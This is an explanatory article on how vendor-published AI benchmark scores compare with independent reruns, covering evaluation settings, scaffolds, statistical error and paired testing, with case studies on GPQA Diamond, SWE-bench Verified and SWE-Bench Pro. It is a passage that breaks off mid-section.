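# How reliable are independent evaluations of AI models compared with vendors' own results?

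## How a model gets a score, and who produces it

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of test scores, often alongside scores for competing models. Each score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Buyers, journalists and governments use these tables to judge which model is better at what. But the vendor, the company that develops the model and publishes the results, also sells the model, so outside organisations run their own tests to check or replace the vendor's figures. These independent evaluators test models they did not develop, though each has to show how independent it is.

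### One row of a vendor's table

Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of real freelance projects such as floor plans, ring designs and animated advertisements. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as that of the professional who originally did the job. In the table, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scores 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8%, and the older Fable 5.1 scores 17.9%.

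Anthropic does not state on that page who ran the four tests. It marks one other row, a robotics simulation, as run internally. For its methods, it refers readers to the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and generally took rivals' figures from their developers or from public leaderboards, though it tested some rival models itself.

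The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built RLI with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. A vendor could hardly run the benchmark alone, because 230 of its 240 projects are private, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic's four percentages correspond to 99, 51, 50 and 43 projects out of 240, which suggests that the models were tested on the full set and that the benchmark's owners had some part in producing the scores. It is still unclear who ran the agents, with what software and budget, and whether the same party did so for all four models.

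Such details can change a comparison. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported RLI results for three earlier models in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, each vendor's own coding agent, and allowed $50 per project, except for Fable 5, which got $150 because its text costs more. Fable 5 reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. The Center has yet to study how spending affects the scores, so nobody can say how much of that lead came from the larger budget. The comparison in Anthropic's November row is also uneven, because Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort while the other models ran at the highest effort they offer.

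### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is a simpler test, with 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions that have four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, used it to trace the steps and choices between a question and a published score.

An evaluator first chooses which version of a benchmark to run, and can change the published tasks. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and dropped 34 of 200 tasks from a programming benchmark because even the reference programs failed too many of the hidden checks. Both changes look sensible, but they make the scores no longer comparable with other people's. Outside evaluators also revise their tests. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its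 Intelligence Index in September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the newer model first with a lower score, 65, probably because the two figures come from different versions of the index.

The evaluation harness, the software that sends tasks to the model and collects its answers, adds instructions to each question to form the prompt. Among the public harnesses that Epoch AI compared, one includes an instruction to think step by step, while another requires the last line to contain only the word "Answer" and a letter. The harness also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The defaults were 0, 0.5 and 1. An evaluator who keeps the defaults adopts the choices of the harness's programmers. These choices seem to matter little on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, the average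 score ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as it varied when the settings stayed the same.

The evaluator then sends the question to the model through an API, an interface for programs. The evaluator chooses the API provider, the company that runs the model on its servers, but the provider controls the software, the limits on answer length and the handling of errors. Even the format of the request can affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese vendor, reports that scores on a test of customer-service conversations differ by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the generic one that many evaluators use.

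A GPQA question needs only this. A task in which the model must write files or operate programs also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act in a loop. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, sometimes from the vendor's own products. On one coding benchmark, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 15%.

A small program grades GPQA by looking for the chosen letter, and a badly written one misses correct answers in an unexpected format. Other benchmarks need a judge. RLI uses a majority vote of three human evaluators, and many tests use a second AI model. A benchmark usually specifies its judge, but evaluators cannot always use it. The original judge for DRACO, a test of research reports, was a Google model that is no longer available, so Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 instead. The DRACO paper found that changing the judge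 can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking.

Finally, the evaluator averages the results of repeated runs. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times, while the standard in Anthropic's card is five trials. The evaluator also decides whether to count a timeout or an empty reply as a wrong answer or to try again, and rarely reports that decision beside the score.

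### Who stands behind a published number

A published score may come from a test the vendor ran on its own model (a self-reported score), a test an outside evaluator ran, or someone else's table. Readers can't tell which from the publisher's name alone. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives results for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. Anthropic ran its own models but copied the 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the public leaderboard. The same card includes scores on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, that the software company Cursor measured itself. Epoch AI runs many tests itself, but the *Remote Labor Index* results on its benchmarking hub come from the leaderboards of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. If the same score appears on the hub and on those leaderboards, it is a single measurement.

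A handful of organisations test models with an in-house pipeline, that is, with their own software, settings, model access and grading:

- Epoch AI is a non-profit that lives mainly on grants and takes some commissioned work.
- METR, a non-profit that relies on donations, studies how far AI agents can work on their own and what risks follow.
- Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, and AI companies are among its customers.
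- Vals AI, a start-up with venture capital behind it, tests models on professional work such as law and finance.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies and live on public money.

Independence depends on more than funding, since most of these bodies also need something from the vendors. Artificial Analysis says it "supported" Anthropic with testing before Fable 5.1 was released. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. METR prints these terms at the top of the summary, so readers can take them into account. Vendors have been more deeply involved in two well-known outside tests, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena.

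### Bias and chance error

Bias is error that pushes a score in the same direction every time someone runs the test the same way. Chance error varies from run to run and from one selection of tasks to another.

The Center for AI Safety found a clear case of bias when it tried to replace RLI's human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the AI judge on four earlier systems until its acceptance rate matched the humans' 3.3%. On two newer models, the AI judge accepted far more projects than humans did: 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. Testing more projects would have made these figures more precise without correcting the bias. A bias that affects all models equally does little harm to a comparison, but this one exaggerated the progress between generations because it inflated only the newer models' scores. It also shrank the gap between the two newest models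 from about two percentage points to one.

Chance error is easier to estimate. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Fable 5.2 on RLI, the standard error is √(0.413 × 0.587/240) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. (Scale Labs says it scores only the 230 private projects, but its leaderboard percentages fit 240. The result is 3.2 points either way.) Chance error stays within two standard errors about 95% of the time, so the score of 41.3% is compatible with anything from roughly 35% to 48%, though Scale Labs gives no such range.

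The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 20.5 points, with a standard error of about 4, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, though differences in the settings used for each model could. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which is too little to rank them.

The formula applies when a model attempts each task once. Counting repeated attempts as extra tasks makes a score look more certain than it is. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science over ten attempts at each of the 70 tasks. Setting *n* = 700 would give a standard error of 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. A given model solves two-thirds of those tasks either nearly always or nearly never, so a tenth attempt at each adds little information, and reducing the error would take more tasks.

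### Three ways to check a score

Repetition means that the same party runs the same test again in the same way. It shows how much the score varies between runs, but it does not reveal bias, because any mistake in the method affects every run.

In a reproduction, a second party reruns the same test with the same settings. This can expose a lucky run, a bug in the first party's software or an unreported setting. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic measured 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5, and the public leaderboard lists 30.0% and 21.4% with the same scaffold. The differences are within chance error, but the leaderboard results count as a reproduction only if someone other than Anthropic ran them, and the card does not state who did. Even a perfect reproduction does not correct flaws in the test itself, such as an incorrect answer key or questions that the model saw in training.

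A replication checks the same claim with a different test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. The same two models scored 17.9% and 20.8% on RLI, less than one standard error apart, so they are about equally good at office work on two quite different tests. The percentages can't be compared across the tests, because Epoch AI's figure measures how much of a grading rubric the models satisfied, while RLI's is the share of whole projects that a client would accept.

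That difference makes disagreements between results hard to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. This seems to conflict with the finding that a model matches professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects, but it does not refute that figure, because the two tests use different tasks and different standards. A failed replication alone does not show which test is the better guide.

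### What each side wants, and what it can do

A vendor benefits from high scores and can get them without falsifying anything. It chooses which benchmarks to report, at which effort level, and which of a rival's published figures to include. When it tests a rival's model itself, it has little reason to search for that model's best settings. Vendors do sometimes publish results that favor a rival. In Anthropic's November table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%.

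The vendor also knows things about its model that an outsider does not. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at medium effort. At higher effort it made small unrequested changes in other files, which the grader counts as failures. An evaluator who chose the maximum setting, a natural choice when looking for a model's best performance, would have reported a lower score and might never have learned why. Evaluators call drawing out what a model can do elicitation, and the vendor usually starts with an advantage in it. But trying several settings and reporting the best score tends to make the result a little too high, because the best score is partly due to luck.

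Independent evaluators have no model to sell, but they compete for attention, which goes to whoever tests a new model first. Epoch AI found that outside API providers serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, so evaluators who hurry to be first are testing models when those providers serve them worst. Evaluators may also want a contract or early access to the next model from the company they are grading.

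Cost is also a handicap for independent evaluators. Artificial Analysis puts the cost of running Fable 5.2 at $26.54 for each task in its index. Safeguards can be a greater handicap. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal whenever a prompt triggered its safety filters. They could count the task as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded such substitutions on roughly 8% of its tasks, so its score reflects a mixture of two models. Anthropic could test the same model without those filters, as Mythos 5, which it had not released to the public. Anthropic also keeps the data that users send to Fable models for 30 days by default, so evaluators with secret questions must either trust the vendor with them or leave the model untested.

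## Eight science-test scores rerun by Epoch AI: a case of agreement

The simplest way to check a vendor's score is to rerun the test, and few tests are easier to rerun than GPQA Diamond. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and guessing would score 25%. In one question, the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, and the other three options are far too small. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the set includes only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right.

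Epoch AI (2024) launched its benchmarking hub with GPQA and one other test, to offer an independent view of AI companies' claims. It later compared its GPQA results with published scores for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It chose the best model it had tested from each company. Most of the published scores came from the vendors' papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

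| Model (vendor) | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
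| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

No published score differed significantly from Epoch AI's rerun, with every p-value well above the 0.05 threshold. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

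The seven scores that vendors reported themselves are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven are higher. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so the standard error of their average is 1.0/√7 ≈ 0.4. The average difference is therefore probably not due to chance, but it amounts to only about two questions out of 198.

The table's 74.9% for Opus 4.1 may belong to the wrong model. Anthropic had published that score for the previous model, Opus 4, without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic's headline score for Opus 4.1 was 80.9%, as Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1* at its release, and was obtained with extended thinking. Leaving Opus 4.1 out hardly changes the average.

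### The z-test and what it can miss

Epoch AI's z-test assumes that the vendor's score differs from the rerun only by chance. It divides the difference between the two scores by Epoch AI's standard error to get *z*, which for GPT-5 is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 ≈ 0.55. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable, which has a bell-curve distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, lands at least that far from zero in either direction. For GPT-5 it is 59%, so chance alone would often produce a difference at least this large. A p-value below 0.05 requires *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96.

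Because the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, the test could flag only large gaps. A published score had to exceed the rerun by 3.9 points for Grok 4, and by 6.3 for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, before the test would flag it. A four-point gap would have gone unflagged for seven of the eight models, and a five-point gap for six of them.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect. Under this test's assumptions, with a standard error of 2.7 points, it would detect a true inflation of four points about 32% of the time and five points about 46% of the time. The inflation would have to be about 7.6 points for the test to reach the conventional 80% power.

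A user's post on Google's developer forum, *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, describes the kind of gap this comparison would miss. Google reported 82.8% and 86.4% on its Gemini release pages, while the scores from the user's own runs and those of Artificial Analysis were three to four points lower. With the standard error in the Gemini row, a gap of that size would give a *z* of only 1.2 to 1.5.

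Epoch AI's comparison could detect cruder inflation, such as a vendor having its model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but found no sign of it. In Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taking the most common of 64 answers raises the score on a mathematics competition from 16.0% to 27.6%. Anthropic labels the two figures, but an unlabelled increase of that size on GPQA would have stood out in the comparison.

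The high p-values are therefore weak evidence that the vendors' scores are accurate. The small differences between the scores are better evidence, and a more suitable test can get more information from them.

### Same model, same questions

If two students sit different exams, the one with the higher mark may have had the easier exam, which isn't possible if they both sit the same one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this comparison to separate the two sources of chance error: the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers from run to run.

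Epoch AI's standard error includes both. It follows the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the questions that could have been asked. That method suits a claim about a model's ability in science. But Epoch AI was checking the model's score on these particular 198 questions, and the vendor used the same ones, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores equally.

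A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a vendor and an evaluator each run a model once on the same 100 questions. Both runs get 70 questions right and 22 wrong. On six questions only the vendor's run is right, and on two only the evaluator's. The vendor reports 76% and the evaluator 72%. If the two runs had used separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.76 × 0.24/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points.

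For the paired standard error, the evaluator subtracts one result from the other on each question. This gives +1 six times, −1 twice and 0 on the other 92 questions. The average difference is 0.04 and the average squared difference is 0.08, so the variance is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The standard error is

√(0.0784/100) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The same four-point gap is now 1.4 standard errors instead of 0.6, because the 92 questions on which the runs agree add almost nothing to the error, regardless of their difficulty.

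The bell curve is only a rough approximation when the result depends on so few questions. It gives this gap a p-value of about 0.15, while an exact calculation for a six-to-two split gives 0.29. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against relying on such approximations for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, a group that includes GPQA Diamond.

The general formula shows what cancels. Let *V*q be the variance, from question to question, in the model's chance of answering correctly. Let *V*a be the average variance of its answers to one question. With *n* questions and *K* runs, the standard error of a single score is

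√((*V*q + *V*a/*K*)/*n*).

When two parties test the same model with the same settings, its chance of success on each question is the same for both, so *V*q drops out of the difference:

√(*V*a(1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂)/*n*).

Both parts can be estimated for Llama 4 Maverick from its row. With one run, *V*q + *V*a would equal 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.221. Epoch AI's standard error of 2.8 points implies that *V*q + *V*a/*K* is 198 × 0.028² ≈ 0.155. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test, and if it did so here, *V*a is about 0.07 and *V*q about 0.15. The choice of questions then accounts for about 97% of the variance behind the published standard error, and that portion has no bearing on whether Meta's figure is correct.

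Meta's 69.8% seems to be an average of at least four runs, because no whole number of correct answers over one, two or three runs rounds to it. If so, the standard error of the gap is at most about 1.1 points, and the 2.8-point gap is hard to explain by chance, even after accounting for the fact that it is the largest of the seven. Epoch AI's test, however, gave a p-value of 0.32 for the same gap.

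Vals AI measured 69.4% for the same model, almost exactly Meta's number, so Epoch AI's lower result probably comes from a difference in settings rather than an overstatement by Meta. Vals AI's scores for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 are also within a point of the published ones. Across these four models, the vendors' scores average 0.2 points above Vals AI's and 1.2 points above Epoch AI's. The vendors' scores in the table may therefore tend to be higher partly because of how Epoch AI runs the test.

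The same estimate is impossible for Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because each score appears to come from a single run, which cannot separate the two kinds of chance error. Their standard errors match what a single run would give, and their scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (145, 142 and 168).

A full paired test would need the vendor's result on every question. Epoch AI publishes logs of its own GPQA runs showing each answer and how the software graded it, but vendors usually publish only a percentage. For a model like Llama 4 Maverick, 16 runs each by Epoch AI and the vendor would be enough to detect a gap of about two points 80% of the time. For Epoch AI's test to detect a gap that often, the gap would have to be nearly eight points.

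Pairing also helps when an evaluator compares two different models, though less, because the models get different questions wrong. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that a gap between typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. In Miller's worked example of 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

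### A ten-point gap, and the settings that might explain it

Epoch AI had earlier found a much larger gap. Anthropic reported 65.0% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The z-test gives *z* ≈ 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001 for this gap, so it would have flagged the model if Epoch AI had included it in the later comparison. That comparison used Anthropic's newer Opus 4.1 instead.

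This gap could have changed a buyer's decision. According to Anthropic, the October version improved on the June version by 5.6 points and beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by 5.9. Epoch AI lists 54% for the June version, 55% for the October version and 57% for a Google model of September 2024 that is apparently Gemini 1.5 Pro. By Epoch AI's figures, the October version improved by only about one point and trailed Google's model by about two. Vals AI's result for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest", 59.3%, is between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for the October version.

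Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to different evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. Both parties asked the model to reason step by step without giving it worked examples. Epoch AI also used an empty system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the question) and gave no credit for answers in the wrong format. That rule lowered three weaker models' scores to 13–15%, well below what guessing would give, but nobody has shown that it also lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by ten points.

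Prompts may have mattered more for older models. Epoch AI reports that the prompt now usually has little effect on simple tests when the model is trained to reason before answering. In its experiment with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80% across settings, a difference that was not statistically significant. But all the runs used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could have detected smaller effects. The experiment makes a ten-point effect unlikely for this model, but an effect of two or three points is still plausible.

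The amount of reasoning a model does affects its score much more than the wording of the prompt. Vals AI measured 76.3% for Opus 4.1 with extended thinking and 70.0% without it. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differ even more. In December 2025 *GPQA*, from Inspect Evals, listed 65.2% after a single run, while Vals AI has 86.6%. Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests, and Epoch AI adapted its GPQA code for its own runs. GPT-5.1 most likely scored lower on Inspect Evals because it did little reasoning. It finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. Both GPT-5.1 results come from outside OpenAI, so independent scores are not always comparable.

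Even two tests run "with thinking" can allow different amounts of it. Anthropic let Opus 4.1 use up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) for its 80.9%. In Vals AI's run, the model used an average of about 2,900 tokens per question and scored 4.6 points lower. Anthropic's figure may be accurate for its own settings but higher than a customer would get without paying for so much text.

### Beyond GPQA

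Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison covers only one model per company and a single benchmark. Agreement is also especially easy to reach on GPQA, because the questions are fixed, each answer is a single letter, and the model uses no tools. The results are good evidence that large vendors did not routinely inflate this kind of score, but much weaker evidence about scores for agents that write software or browse the web.

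A broader comparison from March 2026 found a larger gap. In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) collected 194 pairs of published and independent scores on 15 benchmarks. The published scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship that hosted the project, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

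Those five points don't show that vendors exaggerated. Donahue did not rerun any tests. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the independent scores came from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and most of the vendors' scores came from a website that collects them. A language model matched model and benchmark names and helped judge whether the settings were comparable. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a serious bias toward the reasoning versions of models.

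In the project's example of a matched pair, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond for its model MiMo-V2-Flash, and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. But Vals AI lists the same model at 59.3%, perhaps because it ran the model without the reasoning mode. If the project had used that score, the gap would have been 24 points instead of 0.2. If one pair in five contained a mismatch of that size, the average gap would be about five points even if every vendor had reported its results accurately. Some of the 194 pairs also share a model or benchmark, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the stated interval unless the calculation allowed for this.

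GPQA has become less useful for choosing between models. Epoch AI describes it as clearly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. On Vals AI's final leaderboard, from September 2026, the top ten models score between 93.2% and 95.5%, a range of four or five questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases. GPQA is now mostly useful for checking an evaluator's own testing setup, which is how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used it when testing DeepSeek V4 Pro.

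## Epoch AI's rebuilt coding test: when the independent score was too low

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test for coding agents, takes much more work to rerun than GPQA Diamond. It contains 500 real problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects, almost half of them in the web framework Django. The model receives the problem report (the "issue") and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

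The model succeeds if its repair passes a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one function of the code. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The model doesn't see the new tests. Most repairs are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators judged an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour each. One repair to the mathematics library SymPy changed only five lines.

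The model reads and edits the code through a scaffold, and scaffolds differ a lot in the tools they offer. SWE-agent, for instance, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks each change for errors. A model that could otherwise fix the bug may fail because it isn't used to those tools and gets the format of a command wrong.

Brand and Denain found that in Epoch AI's own 2025 runs, which used SWE-agent's tools, some models often failed to call the tools and therefore failed the task. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33%, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using another scaffold, Agentless. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's and DeepSeek's scores for DeepSeek R1 had differed by only 0.2 points.

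Evaluators call it under-elicitation when the way they run a test keeps a model from performing as well as it can. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11%. These are apparently percentage points, and they are the largest differences found, so a typical switch would matter less. Weaker models are generally more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

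### The upgrade of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI made major changes to its scaffold, the agents' environments and the token limits. When it reran key models, their scores improved significantly, according to the version log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The models had not changed, so the old scores had probably understated what they could do. The new version also blocks the most obvious ways of copying a solution, which makes it less likely that scores rose because cheating became easier.

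The log doesn't list the old scores or separate the effects of the three changes. A blog post about the upgrade, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), reports 68% for GPT-5.1, compared with OpenAI's 76.3%, but it is unclear which version of the test produced the 68%. The 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 is the clearest example of a low score from before the upgrade.

Three models from late 2025 show how much of the gap remains. The vendors' scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* and, for Anthropic and Google, from a comparison in the trade magazine R&D World. Two other outside parties, the benchmark's own developers and Vals AI, tested models with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the bash command line. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports the developers' results, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* contains its leaderboard.

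| Model | Vendor's score (%) | Epoch AI (%) | Vals AI (%) | Benchmark's developers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 77 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 74 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 73 | 76.4 | – |

The coding scores Epoch AI now lists are still 3 to 6 points below the vendors', compared with an average of about one point on GPQA. Epoch AI's coding scores have a standard error of about 2 points. Since both sides used nearly the same tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap for GPT-5.2.

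All three outside scores for GPT-5.2 are at least four points below OpenAI's. Each outside party used a simple general-purpose scaffold, which could have made all three scores too low, so their agreement doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated.

The two mini-SWE-agent leaderboards also roughly reproduce each other's results. For the six best models on the developers' list, the scores differ by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and neither leaderboard is consistently higher. But the agreement is not close enough to rank models with similar scores. Willison noted that Opus 4.5 had beaten the newer Opus 4.6 by about a point. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Opus 4.6 is ahead by 1.8 points, and both differences are small enough to be chance.

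### Inside the new version

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't work reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. Vendors have left out tasks too. OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it used all 500 for later releases. Leaving out the 16 tasks would raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model failed all of them and solved the rest. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect. Without those tasks, GPT-5 mini would score 59.8% instead of 59.9% on the developers' leaderboard.

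The prompt describes the issue, the project, the available tools and the token budget. It also tells the model not to modify the tests, because the project's original tests will grade the repair. A model that renamed a function and updated the tests to match might write good code and still fail.

In each turn the model can reason and take one action, then sees the result and a reminder of its remaining budget. It has three tools: bash, a text editor modelled on Anthropic's, and an OpenAI-style tool called apply_patch, which applies a set of changes to files. Epoch AI chose the two editing tools because they go with the two leading APIs for coding and other developers often adopt them. Every model gets the same scaffold, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic may have a slight advantage because one of the editing tools resembles their own developer's. Gemini 3 Pro did a little better with bash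 alone at Vals AI (76.4%) than with all three tools at Epoch AI (73%), though the difference is too small to show whether the tools put it at a disadvantage.

The token limits are 2 million new tokens per task, including reasoning, and 20 million cached ones. Cached tokens pile up because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every turn, and the vendor's server keeps the part that it has already processed. If each turn adds *t* tokens, then over *k* turns the model rereads

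*t* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

cached tokens. At 2,000 tokens a turn, 100 turns add only 200,000 new tokens but 9.9 million cached ones, and the model would reach the 20 million limit after about 140 turns. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this only in abnormal cases, such as a model stuck in a loop, so the limits should have little effect on the scores.

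The agents work in a bare Linux container without network access. Epoch AI also removes all of the project's Git history, the record of changes to its code, from after the original issue, because that history includes the human fix and a model could look it up.

### A better model or a better test?

In the log, Epoch AI gives each version a number and a date and notes whether it expects the changes to affect scores. By early March 2026, three smaller updates had followed the major one. Among other things, they added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds and corrected the token count for Google's models. Epoch AI expected none of them to change existing scores, though it lists no reruns in the log to confirm this. The standard graph shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so readers don't see scores from the old scaffold next to new ones.

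Suppose an evaluator tested model A on the old version of a test and model B on the new one. The difference between their scores has two parts:

B(new) − A(old) = [B(new) − A(new)] + [A(new) − A(old)].

The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the effect of changing the test. Separating them requires a score for model A on the new version, so the reruns of key models matter as much as the log. Models that Epoch AI didn't rerun have no score on the new version.

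Changes in how a test is run can raise a score more than switching to a newer model does. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder coding test from Scale AI, which first published a score of 23.3% for GPT-5. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports 36.3% for a rerun with no limit on cost and up to 250 turns. The current leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists GPT-5 at 41.8% and the newer Opus 4.5 at 45.9%. Anyone who compares Opus 4.5 with the original GPT-5 score will see a gain of 22.6 points, but 18.5 of those points come from changes in how Scale tested GPT-5, which leaves a difference of 4.1 points between the two models.

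On the same leaderboard, Scale Labs still lists results from runs with a cost limit and at most 50 turns, marked in grey. GPT-5.2's score of 29.9% is probably one of them, because it is 12 points below the older GPT-5's. OpenAI reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on this benchmark, so a reader who misses the grey might suspect OpenAI of inflating the score by more than 25 points.

### Two shared scaffolds, two different winners

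SWE-Bench Pro became more important in February 2026, when OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified over faulty tasks and contamination and recommended Pro instead, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

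The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested models on it with Terminus-2, another scaffold that offers only a command line. CAIS also ran the GPT-5.4 family with OpenAI's Codex to check its setup by trying to reproduce OpenAI's scores. The table combines CAIS's results, from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, with those of Scale Labs, which ran two of the models with mini-SWE-agent.

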